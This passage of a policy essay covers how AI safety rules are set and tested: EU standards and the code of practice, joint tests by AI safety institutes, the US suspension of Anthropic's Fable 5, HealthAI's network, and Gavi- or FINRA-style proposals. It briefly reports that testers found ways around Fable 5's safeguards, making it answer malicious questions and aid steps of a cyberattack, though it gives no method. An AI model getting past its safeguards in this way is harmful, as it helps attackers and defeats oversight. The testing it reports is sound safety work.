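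Neither figure measures how much work each side does. For *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* (2025), Huw Roberts and Marta Ziosi interviewed 50 people who write AI standards, use them or work on alternatives. One interviewee contrasted well-paid experts who spend 80 hours a week on standards with civil society representatives who struggle to find five hours. Another estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process.

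Some interviewees also said that certain large technology companies place experts in several national committees. Each country has one vote at ISO and IEC, so a company with staff in five delegations can influence five votes. CEN and CENELEC weight votes by country size, so a seat in a small country's delegation is less useful there. Interviews cannot establish how often these experts changed a country's position. Not all AI companies take part, and interviewees described OpenAI as largely absent.

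The Commission defends industry's role because companies have the expertise to turn legal requirements into technical specifications and are the main users of those specifications. It rejected the campaigners' proposal to apply the rules for its own expert groups because those rules require members to declare that they have no conflict of interest. AI developers could not make that declaration, so the committee would lose their knowledge.

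The European Medicines Agency handles the same problem by letting drug companies help draft guidelines but leaving their adoption to regulators. Company staff also cannot judge medicines. In AI, national standards organizations adopt the standards, and the Commission decides only whether they gain legal effect.

The Commission has some ways to influence the drafting. Seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as observers, and in February 2025 about a dozen staff reviewed all the drafts and found problems, including requirements with the wrong level of detail. The EU also funds four groups that represent small firms, consumers, workers and the environment in all kinds of standards work. Annual grants average €1.37 million for the consumer group, ANEC, and €366,000 for the trade unions. The small firms' group, Small Business Standards, chairs the working group responsible for the risk management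 and quality management standards.

It is hard to establish whether companies have captured JTC 21. The best test would be to compare companies' and consumer groups' proposals with the final text, but outsiders cannot do this because CEN and CENELEC do not release working documents. Their code of conduct also forbids participants to reveal who said what without consent. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no official figures on which interests the experts represent. On the standards platform, it can see only which national organization appointed each expert.

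### Are the standards law, and must they be free to read?

The confidentiality matters more because the finished standards are part of EU law. That principle comes from a lawsuit by James Elliott Construction, an Irish builder, against the supplier of stone that swelled under a Dublin building and cracked its floors. The case depended on a European standard for such material, and the Irish Supreme Court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether it could interpret that standard. In 2016 the Court of Justice said it could, because a harmonised standard becomes part of EU law once the Official Journal publishes its reference. It relied partly on the Commission's duty to monitor the drafting in detail and check the final text.

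Harmonised standards form part of EU law, but people often have to pay to read them because standards bodies earn money by selling their documents. DIN charges at least €173.40 for the bilingual draft of the risk management standard. Two nonprofits, Public.Resource.Org in the United States and Right to Know in Ireland, asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, three on toys and one on nickel. The Commission refused in order to protect commercial interests. On 5 March 2024 the Court of Justice ruled for the nonprofits, finding an overriding public interest in disclosure.

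The Commission accepts that it must now disclose standards that form part of EU law, which should include EN 18286. But it argues that the ruling does not cover drafts, minutes or experts' contributions, because they have no legal effect. It says it would generally have to refuse requests for these documents, because releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

In April 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, noted that the Court had not ruled either way on agendas, minutes and lists of participants (*Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*). She closed the inquiry on 25 November. Her decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards properly. It also encouraged the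 Commission to press the standards bodies to be more open.

That finding clears the Commission but doesn't solve the campaigners' practical problem. Anyone can ask to see an approved standard, but by then the drafters have made their choices. CEN and CENELEC reply that they have been more open about AI than about other standards, with a public website and a newsletter that has about 500 subscribers. People can learn from these what the committee is working on, but not who argued for what.

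### Should standards bodies leave the detail to others?

Roberts and Ziosi focused on one difficult case, standards against harmful bias in large language models. They chose interviewees for a wide range of views, so their findings show which problems exist but not how common they are. ISO standards take 18, 24 or 36 months to write, while developers update their models far more often. The European risk management standard had already taken 31 months when the German enquiry closed. Faster procedures exist, but Roberts and Ziosi warn that lighter scrutiny makes it easier for companies to shape the result.

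Wider participation can make standards more representative, but it can also slow the work. Some interviewees said that newcomers who could not regularly attend reopened questions the committee had nearly settled.

Some questions have no technical answer that every country could accept. A US rule of thumb treats hiring as possibly discriminatory if one group's selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's rate. One interviewee said a company could not legally use a standard based on this rule in the United Kingdom. It is therefore much easier for an international committee to agree that companies must measure bias than to agree on a limit.

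Roberts and Ziosi propose that bodies such as ISO concentrate on established problems and general procedures, while faster organizations supply details that change often, such as tests for new models. The faster organizations they suggest are industry consortia such as MLCommons, which publishes benchmarks, and AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. MLCommons already has a formal link to the ISO/IEC committee on AI, but the institutes' ties to standards bodies appear weak.

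The proposal fits the strengths of each type of organization, but it adds another layer of delegation. Suppose a European standard requires companies to test for bias with a particular benchmark. If the standard cites a fixed version, it will soon be out of date. If it cites whatever version is current, a consortium that includes AI companies could change what the law requires in practice without a new review by the Commission. To prevent this, the Commission or a safety institute could approve each new version, which would be much quicker than rewriting the standard.

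### A code instead of a standard

The EU relies on a code of practice, rather than standards, for general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini. As of October 2026, the Commission had not asked for any standards on these models, according to the European Parliament briefing.

The AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, appointed independent experts to lead the drafting, among them the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. About 1,000 companies, academics, campaign groups and others took part. Model developers also had their own workshops with the drafters, which campaigners criticised as privileged access. The drafting took about ten months, from autumn 2024 to the code's publication on 10 July 2025. Nearly three and a half years passed between the Commission's first request for AI standards and its approval of one.

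| | Harmonised standards | Code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Who drafts | Experts appointed by national standards organizations | Independent experts appointed by the AI Office |
| What it covers | High-risk AI systems | General-purpose AI models |
| Legal benefit | Presumption of conformity | A recognised way to show compliance, without the presumption |
| Main enforcer | National authorities | AI Office |

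Two chapters of the code, on transparency and copyright, apply to all providers of general-purpose models. The third, on safety and security, applies only to the few companies whose models are advanced enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. One of its commitments requires these companies to decide who oversees risks, who manages them, who supports and monitors the work, and who provides independent assurance, and to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power.

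Even this needed more explanation. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published in October 2026, is a legal analysis of that single commitment with a checklist for companies.

Signing the code is voluntary. By August 2025 about 26 companies had signed, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The drafters knew that companies could refuse to sign, and that a code without the largest developers would be of little use. This gave the companies some influence over the text, much as donors have over Gavi.

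Meta must comply with the Act even though it refused to sign the code. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents from any provider of a general-purpose model, test the model, and require the provider to change it or withdraw it from the EU market. The Commission can fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Signatories can point to the code as evidence that they comply, while Meta must prove it another way. If the AI Office accepts weaker evidence from Meta than the code requires of signatories, other companies will have less reason to remain signatories.

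## How do AI safety institutes and HealthAI carry shared norms into national practice?

Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice agree to test their most advanced models for serious risks. A regulator can judge those tests only if somebody independent knows how to run them. Several governments created AI safety institutes to build that skill and to advise ministers.

The AI safety institutes' international network has ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. After talks in San Diego in December 2025, the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made the UK its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on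 AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. China and India have their own institutes but are not members.

The new name matches a narrower aim. Members want to agree on how to measure what advanced models can do, so that officials in Canada can understand and trust a test done in Singapore. The network does not set limits on what models may do.

### Three joint tests

The first joint test, in October and November 2024, was a trial of methods. The American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, on school mathematics, reading comprehension and general knowledge in many languages. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, their experts met weekly and wrote down their choices, such as how much randomness to allow in the model's answers and how long they could be. Such details matter because a model that is cut off halfway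 through a calculation may fail a problem it could have solved. The teams discussed how their choices affected the scores, and used two testing platforms, Moonshot and Inspect, to see how the tools could work together.

None of those questions measured danger. The second exercise came closer by examining how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the UK led it, and Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea took part, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The teams tested two open models in ten languages, including Kiswahili and Telugu. They found that the models' safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm, and that AI graders did not always agree with human reviewers. These findings are useful to a country like Kenya, where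 a model that passed safety tests in English may still give a harmful answer in Kiswahili.

The third exercise, published in July 2025, covered AI agents, which plan actions and use tools to carry them out. The same three countries led tests on fraud, cybersecurity and leaks of sensitive information, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). Participants focused on methodological problems because few people had experience testing agents.

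The institutes' testing exercises are better evidence about testing methods than about the models tested. The institutes learned where their methods differed, but the exercises produced no pass mark, so a regulator could not have used the results to approve or reject a product.

### Guidance for outside evaluators

In July 2026 the members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed their first guidance, *Best Practice* (2026). It covers tests that a computer can grade and is for third-party evaluators, organizations that test other people's models.

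Suppose an evaluator wants to measure how well a model finds flaws in software. The guidance recommends defining that skill precisely, then choosing an existing set of test questions that measures it. The questions should not be so easy that every leading model gets nearly all of them right, and the model should not have seen the answers during training. The evaluator then sets the scoring rules and checks a sample of the automatic grades against human judgement.

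The next step is capability elicitation, adjusting the instructions and settings until the model performs at the level the evaluator wants to measure. Without this step, a low score might only mean that the model misunderstood the question or refused to answer. But an evaluator who adjusts too much can tune the model to the test and get a score the model would not achieve elsewhere.

The guidance leaves out much of what a regulator needs. It does not cover attempts to break a model's safeguards, studies of whether a model helps people do harm, or tests of how likely a model is to misbehave. It also does not cover how to interpret results, so an official who learns that a model found 40% of the flaws still has to decide whether that makes it too dangerous to sell. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post by the British institute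 now called the AI Security Institute, says members intend to write more guidance, particularly on agents.

Much of the guidance builds on a draft by the US centre, which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST (2026) said that the network's early consensus reflected many of the centre's own efforts, and that the centre would "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. A norm that started in one national agency is therefore becoming international. The guidance also draws on work from Singapore, the research organization RAND and the nonprofit evaluator METR, and it is hard to see how its advice on scoring would favour American companies, which weakens the case that a powerful state has captured the process.

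### Testing without the power to compel

Most institutes cannot make a company hand over a model, fix a flaw or delay a release. They usually get access by agreement and report problems to the developer, who decides what to do. In October 2026 OpenAI signed an agreement to explore safety research with NASK, a Polish research institute, and said its existing work with the American and British institutes had helped fix security flaws in AI agents. This work influences company practice but bypasses the national regulator. An institute that depends on a developer's goodwill for access to the next model also has a reason to avoid a public dispute.

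A lack of money also limits some institutes. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* called the US centre's funding precarious and put its budget at about a tenth of its British counterpart's.

The EU is the main exception. Its AI Office represents it in the network and enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Under the code of practice, companies that test the most advanced models must show that their evaluations are valid and that others can reproduce them. The network's guidance uses the same ideas and refers to the code, but the code appeared a year earlier, so the EU did not take the requirement from the guidance.

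South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, gives its institute a legal basis but does not make the institute's test methods compulsory. There is no clear example of a member that has written the network's methods into law or its procurement terms. Procurement would be the easier route, because a ministry could, without new legislation, require bidders to document their tests as the guidance recommends.

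### The United States in 2026

The US has a safety institute, strong legal powers and most of the leading AI companies. Yet in 2026 its government restricted two advanced models without relying on any published test from its institute.

In April the AI company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order in response to such models. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under the framework, a company could give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, which the company and the government would choose together.

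The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the framework covers, using classified tests of their hacking ability. The departments only have to consult NIST, which houses the safety centre, through the Commerce Department. The order also states that this part does not authorise compulsory licensing of new models.

#### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model for general use, on 9 June. Within a few hours of testing, the British institute found a way around its safeguards that made it answer malicious questions. After two more days of testing, the method sometimes worked for several steps of a cyberattack, according to the institute's red team lead, quoted in SiliconANGLE (2026).

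On 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5. Anthropic withdrew both models from all customers. The British finding may have played no part in the order. Anthropic attributed the order to a report by Amazon researchers who had also found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

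Anthropic called the order a possible misunderstanding. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases but wanted a process set out in statute, according to *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5* (2026). Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* similarly criticized the government for using no formal testing process and no agreed threshold for danger.

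Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic added safeguards, and customers began to regain access the next day. The order got a result faster than any standards committee could have, but it also cut off customers around the world who had no part in the decision. Rasser (2026) counted 18 days without the models and argued for intermediate options in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. The shutdown may not have been necessary, because Anthropic might have added the safeguards after a private warning.

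In this episode, British testers had evidence of a weakness but no power over an American company. The Commerce Department had that power but published no test to justify using it. A rule set in advance for what should happen after such a finding would have linked the testers' evidence to the department's power, even if a different institute had done the testing.

#### A strained use of export law

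Export controls normally stop sensitive goods and technology from reaching foreign buyers. In *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), Brian Egan, a former legal adviser at the State Department and the National Security Council, called their use against Anthropic "unprecedented".

An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog explained why the law was a poor fit. Showing controlled technology to a foreigner can count as an export, but a model's future answers do not exist yet, and the Commerce Department's export bureau has said that potential access is not enough to count as one. The government could instead have put the models on its list of controlled items, but the category that would have covered model weights, the numbers that make a trained model work, came from a Biden-era rule that the Trump administration had rescinded in May 2025.

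Writers on Just Security argued that courts would quickly stop any compulsory permit scheme without a statutory basis. Eighteen days left little time to find out whether courts would have stopped the export controls.

#### Voluntary, or a licence in practice?

Two weeks after the order against Anthropic, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. In early July the administration agreed to a wider launch. Stanciuc (2026) reported on 4 August in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the White House had completed the framework. According to the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, only the participating companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, know its details.

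In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026), Adam Conner argues that this amounts to licensing. He reasons that OpenAI cooperated knowing what had just happened to Anthropic, so every request now carries an implicit threat of export controls. He fears a president could use secret rules to favour friendly companies or punish critics, and wants Congress to require disclosure and court review, and perhaps to create a power to overrule restrictions.

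The Center is a liberal think tank that opposes the administration on many subjects, but Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have taken it. The main dispute is whether a company can decline a review and still release its model without reprisal. If one does, his case will weaken considerably. Until then, OpenAI's caution is consistent with his account, but also with a desire to avoid a hacking scandal.

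In *The Many Open Questions*, published in October in the legal publication Lawfare, Conner (2026) pointed out that the public still did not know which models the framework covers, who has access to it, or whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to the network because if American companies need Washington's consent before giving the British or Japanese institute early access to their models, those institutes may lose the access that makes them useful. The order does not mention foreign institutes.

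The government has reasons for some secrecy. Published hacking tests could help attackers, and developers might train models on them. Semafor's commentator suspected the government had little to hide yet, because the methods were still immature. The commentator also noted that nobody approves medicines by secret methods. The European Medicines Agency publishes its reasoning even though companies have trade secrets.

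A compromise proposed in Tech Policy Press would have officials keep the tests classified but publish a screen based on computing power or capability, so that developers know whether the rules apply to them. Canada's safety institute has similarly suggested that evaluators be open about a test's purpose and method but hold back dangerous data. The US belongs to the same network but has not followed that advice in its own framework.

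The US centre at NIST became the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* after a September order made "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI. It remains industry's main government contact for testing commercial systems, but the June order gives the National Security Agency the final decision on which models need special treatment.

### HealthAI's path for a country

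HealthAI is a Geneva nonprofit that helps governments regulate AI in health care, and it had 18 staff in 2025. It cannot block a product either, but it works directly with the public bodies that can, or with the ministries above them. Its Global Regulatory Network is the closest AI equivalent to the health bodies in earlier sections, although it gives countries advice and training rather than vaccines or grants.

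Suppose a health ministry wants to regulate software that looks for tuberculosis in chest X-rays. HealthAI describes a path with four phases, numbered from zero:

- **Phase 0, qualification.** HealthAI meets the ministry and the regulator and reviews four things: how well the country's aims match the network's, whether the government is committed, how ready its regulation is, and what it will contribute.
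- **Phase 1, agreement.** The country signs a membership agreement, which includes terms for sharing data.
- **Phase 2, assessment.** HealthAI reviews the country's rules, runs a workshop there, and writes a report on the gaps with a plan for closing them.
- **Phase 3, training.** HealthAI trains local officials, introduces its tools and reviews progress every year.

Officials would learn, for example, how to check whether the X-ray software works on their own country's patients. The training draws on guidance from WHO and from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, whose members have mostly been larger regulators. HealthAI interprets existing norms and helps regulators use them, but the country still has to write its own rules and decide on each product.

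Because Phase 0 tests readiness, it may favour countries that already have functioning regulators, though HealthAI offers to help the others meet its criteria. Later improvements among members could therefore partly reflect which countries HealthAI admitted.

#### The directory and the warning system

HealthAI is building a public directory of AI health tools that member countries have registered, with a public launch planned for 2026. An official considering the X-ray software could look up whether the UK or Singapore had registered it and under what description. The directory would make reliance easier, but a listing would be only as good as the national check behind it.

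The warning system is for problems found after a product is sold. If hospitals in Brazil found that the software missed tuberculosis in patients with HIV, the Brazilian authorities could alert the other members, who could then check their own hospitals. HealthAI's web page lists the system among the benefits of membership, but according to its *Annual Report 2025*, HealthAI was still building the system in 2026 and would not begin trials until early 2027.

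### Who joined, and who signed?

The network had ten member countries by July 2026.

| Country | Joined | Who signed |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | June 2025 | Medicines regulator (MHRA) |
| Singapore | July 2025 | Ministry of Health |
| India | September 2025 | A public health research institute and IndiaAI, the government's AI programme |
| Zambia | September 2025 | Ministry of Health |
| Vietnam | October 2025 | Ministry of Health's information centre |
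| Brazil | October 2025 | Ministry of Health |
| Indonesia | November 2025 | Ministry of Health's data centre |
| Peru | January 2026 | Ministry of Health |
| Philippines | January 2026 | HealthAI does not name the signatory |
| Portugal | July 2026 | Medicines regulator (INFARMED) |

The dates come from HealthAI's web page. Its annual report gives different dates for some countries, including 1 December for Zambia. The report also lists Rwanda among the countries that had finalised agreements to join in early 2026, but Rwanda was not among the ten in July.

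Only two countries signed through a regulator. That matters less where the ministry itself licenses medical devices, as in Indonesia, or is closely linked to the regulator, as in Singapore, where Raymond Chua signed for the ministry and also heads the regulator. But Brazil's device regulator, Anvisa, is separate from the ministry that signed. India's is separate from both of its signatories, so the agreement does not commit the office that approves medical devices there to anything. India accounts for more than half of the population of HealthAI's member countries, which HealthAI put at nearly a third of the world's total.

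### Who pays HealthAI, and what do they get?

HealthAI's public funders include the UK, Norway, Singapore's health ministry and Canada's International Development Research Centre. Fondation Botnar and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation also contribute. The drug company Merck KGaA renewed its support in 2025, and Johnson & Johnson and Amazon Web Services joined as corporate partners. HealthAI's annual report gives no amounts for individual funders, so readers cannot tell what share of the budget comes from companies.

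The companies have a commercial interest in the subject because Johnson & Johnson sells medical devices and Amazon sells the computing services that many AI tools run on. HealthAI presents faster, standards-based approvals as a benefit of joining its network. Faster approvals can help patients as well as manufacturers, so promoting them does not show that companies have influenced HealthAI, but its advice could coincide with their commercial interests.

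HealthAI's funders have their own advisory body, the Funders' Council, which first met in June 2025. Its members receive strategic and technical briefings and, according to HealthAI, can "formally contribute to strategic decisions". HealthAI says the members have experience in government, philanthropy and industry. The Council is open to all funders, so companies that fund HealthAI can join, although the annual report does not list which ones have.

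The Council's chair sits on HealthAI's board but cannot vote. The chair is a public official, as is the vice-chair, who comes from Norway's aid agency. Funders can exert more influence through their grants. One of HealthAI's goals for 2026 was to secure its entire 2027 budget by the end of the year, which suggests that it cannot count on funding far in advance.

Chua chairs the Council, and his ministry funds HealthAI. He also signed Singapore's membership agreement and leads the regulator that would list products in the directory. His experience is useful to a small organization, but he would be in an awkward position if HealthAI had to criticise Singapore's regulation.

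Christoph Benn, who chairs HealthAI's board, directed external relations at the Global Fund from 2003 to 2018. His job included raising money from donors, and he was there when governments froze their payments over the 2011 fraud reports. HealthAI's board is set up differently from the Fund's, where recipient governments, NGOs and affected communities hold half the votes. HealthAI's annual report mentions a non-voting seat for funders but none for member countries or patients, and does not explain how board members are chosen.

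HealthAI may face a sharper conflict of interest as it adds tools. It is developing a rapid review that hospitals, buyers and investors can use to compare AI products at an early stage. If a product from one of its corporate funders goes through that review, people will reasonably ask who set the criteria. HealthAI could respond by publishing the criteria, the results and each funder's contribution.

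### Activity and results

HealthAI's published figures mostly measure activity. In 2025 its staff took part in about 59 events, and its wider community of practice grew to more than 400 institutions. An online course for sub-Saharan Africa drew 430 registrations; 128 people attended the first session and 50 to 90 attended later ones. HealthAI also reported high satisfaction among participants. These figures show interest, but the officials who take part may work for agencies with no legal power over software.

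HealthAI's work in Zambia is the most concrete example. It held a two-day workshop in Lusaka in November 2025, attended by 15 people. Registrants came mainly from the health ministry, the military medical service and two health research organizations. HealthAI does not mention the national medicines regulator among these main groups, though the regulator may have sent someone. The workshop was part of Phase 2 and came before the main training, so it would be too early to expect new rules a few weeks later.

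HealthAI may have more direct influence in the UK. Its chief executive, Ricardo Baptista Leite, joined a national commission in October 2025 that advises the British regulator on new rules for AI in health care. But the commission also includes clinicians, patient advocates and people from Google and Microsoft, so it would be hard to trace a particular rule to him. The UK also had an experienced regulator long before it joined HealthAI's network.

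HealthAI has not reported that its help led any country to change a national rule, or any regulator to approve, refuse or withdraw a product. In its plan, HealthAI described 2026 as the year to move from building the network to achieving measurable results. Nearly everything published about the network comes from HealthAI or from governments announcing that they have joined, and there appears to be no independent evaluation.

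Because countries join HealthAI at different times, an evaluator could compare early members with similar countries that join later. For each country, the evaluator would record whether the regulator has legal authority over AI software, how many tools it has assessed, how long its decisions take and how often it refuses or restricts a product. If early members improve sooner, HealthAI can reasonably claim some credit. Zambia would be a good place to start, because its small regulator has more to gain from outside help than the British one.

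## Would a body modelled on Gavi or a medicines agency work for AI safety?

No AI body yet has both money to offer governments, as Gavi does, and legal weight like that of the European Medicines Agency (EMA). Researchers, UN officials and AI companies have proposed organizations that would have one or the other. Some cite the health bodies by name, and others borrow only their methods.

### A fund that offers access

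*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) outlines four possible organizations: an expert commission, a standard-setting body that might also monitor compliance, a joint safety research project, and a "Frontier AI Collaborative". The last of these draws on Gavi and the Global Fund. Governments and companies would run it together, and it would buy access to advanced AI, or pay developers to adapt it, for countries that the market serves badly.

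The case for the Collaborative is partly about fairness. Commercial systems may handle a country's languages poorly, cost too much, or come with restrictions that prevent local developers from building on them. Ho and colleagues also suggest, more speculatively, that the Collaborative could give states access to the technology if they accepted stricter AI regulation or limits on military AI, much as vaccine support can come with conditions.

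The paper identifies two serious problems. Access to AI does little for a country without the education, infrastructure and local firms to use it, and putting those in place could cost far more than the AI itself. A general-purpose model that helps a hospital may also help an attacker, a risk Gavi doesn't face with measles vaccines. Several of its authors worked for Google DeepMind or OpenAI, which could sell to such a body, but the paper discusses the idea's weaknesses frankly.

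### What the UN has done

The UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI recommended a global fund in 2024, along with a network of centres to build skills in poorer countries. In the Global Digital Compact, adopted that September, member states asked only for voluntary financing options that took the fund proposal into account, and the Secretary-General has since submitted them, according to the United Nations' *Objective 5.9*.

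Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building* lists options including grants that depend on results, joint financing with development banks, and bonds that raise money immediately against donors' future pledges. The Global Fund already pays by results, and Gavi has used such bonds since 2006.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for $3 billion for the fund at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, as reported in UN News' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026). That is about a quarter of what donors pledged to the Global Fund in its latest round. The capacity network has moved faster, and Guterres has since thanked member states for responding to his call to form one, according to the United Nations.

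The AI fund would pay for skills, data, affordable computing power and local industry. Guterres's list includes no safety condition, so the plan currently resembles Gavi's spending more than its influence over what governments do.

Governments discussed these subjects at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026. Delegations came from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. They could not make commitments there because the Dialogue is not a negotiating forum. It also received no new money from the UN's regular budget, as Camelli and de Mooij (2026) point out in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

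In more than 1,500 written submissions made during the preparations, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to Tanner, Kerry and colleagues in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). A fund could link the two by helping governments build capacity on the condition that they adopt the testing rules other groups want. In *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), three legal scholars conclude that access to AI, together with the ability to govern it, is the theme most likely to produce commitments. They found little in the governments' statements about where states should deal with AI's risks to peace and security.

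The Dialogue meets again in New York on 3–4 May 2027, and its mandate covers no later session. The main difficulty, as the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) points out, is that the forum's universal membership gives it legitimacy but also makes agreement harder.

### A temporary institution paid for by foundations

Harris and Deb (2024) proposed starting an international AI institution without waiting for governments. In *Philanthropy's Urgent Opportunity to Create the Interim International AI Institution*, they ask foundations for tens of millions of dollars to employ 50 to 60 experts for three years. The experts would help legislators anywhere in the world draft AI laws, and would design and test a licensing standard before any country had to use one. The founders would then hand the institution over to the UN.

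Harris and Deb accept that philanthropic money is never apolitical and that the institution would need checks on its funders. Their main precedent is Ted Turner's $1 billion gift to UN causes in 1997, which UN officials help to oversee through a joint committee. They also cite the Gates Foundation's support for the World Health Organization (WHO). That example is more awkward because donors have restricted much of WHO's voluntary funding to purposes they chose. Deb worked for Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organization, when the paper appeared.

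The UN opened its own Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies in January 2025, so there is now less need for a temporary coordinator. The offer to help legislators is still useful because many governments have written AI strategies without the staff to turn them into enforceable rules.

### Using the bodies that exist

Founding an organization is hard. The literature review *International AI Institutions* covers 49 proposals for new AI bodies but notes that states increasingly prefer to extend existing rules or adapt existing institutions. Under this approach, ISO would keep writing standards, the safety institutes would keep testing models, and the UN would help them work together. At a July meeting that Tanner and colleagues summarise, one speaker compared the UN's role to an orchestra conductor's.

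Camelli and de Mooij propose a roadmap for coordination that includes a common framework for testing the most advanced models, minimum disclosure rules, and templates that states could use to recognise each other's checks. None of this requires a new organisation, but existing bodies leave out many countries. Camelli and de Mooij count 118 that take part in none of the international AI governance initiatives outside the UN.

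A network could also accommodate rival organizations more easily than a single agency could. By late July, 29 countries had signed an agreement to establish China's World AI Cooperation Organization. Tanner and colleagues report that no Western countries and few African ones had signed.

### A regulator that the companies build themselves

The proposal closest to becoming an organization comes from the AI companies and draws on finance rather than health. Its model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, industry-funded body that polices US brokerage firms under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission.

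At the G7 summit in June 2026, AI executives discussed an international standards forum that the United States might lead, an idea from OpenAI's Sam Altman (Semafor, *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models*, 2026). In July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led body modelled on FINRA that could also slow the industry down if necessary (Constantin, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*, 2026). Companies would submit models up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first and later as a condition of selling in the United States (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*).

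The supervised version then stalled because a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic now plan to launch a body without government oversight by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and certify outside auditors, but its enforcement powers are still undefined, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026).

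The plan has no public supervisor, which is an important part of the FINRA model. The Securities and Exchange Commission can overturn FINRA's decisions, and brokerage firms that deal with the public generally have to join. An AI company could leave the new authority if it disliked a finding. *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (Gadinis, 2026) makes a case for keeping the White House at a distance, but it proposes independent standard-setting and auditing instead. A body run by the three companies it oversees would not be independent.

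### Would a developer's government want what a fund offers?

Gavi influences governments because they want vaccines and cannot easily pay for them. AI safety rules mainly need to reach a few rich companies in a few powerful states, especially the United States and China, whose governments do not need grants. The UN's scientific panel estimates that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, according to Tanner and colleagues.

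The best reply is that access to advanced AI can take the place of money. After Washington's order led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, many members of Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on technology supply chains, sought reassurance that they would keep access to American models. States that build no advanced AI would therefore gain from a safety agreement that guaranteed them access. Ho and colleagues also suggest a penalty, in which states could refuse AI from countries that an international body had not certified, much as they refuse flights from countries with inadequate aviation oversight.

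UNICEF buys vaccines for Gavi and accepts only those that meet WHO's standards, so Gavi's money influences manufacturers as well as health ministries. Governments could similarly pool their orders for AI services and buy only from developers that passed a common test.

Pooled orders from poor countries would be too small to work alone. Guterres described $3 billion as less than 1% of a single technology company's annual revenue. The buyers would have to include large markets such as the EU, India or Japan, which already have their own bargaining power. A Gavi-style fund is therefore a good way to help poorer governments use and regulate AI, but a weak way to control the companies that build it. It would have no influence over a government that builds a dangerous model for its own military.

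### Can an agency approve something that keeps changing?

Every batch of a vaccine should be the same, but an AI developer can retrain a model, connect it to new tools or change its safeguards at any time, so a certificate might describe a version that no longer exists. Users also keep finding ways around the safeguards.

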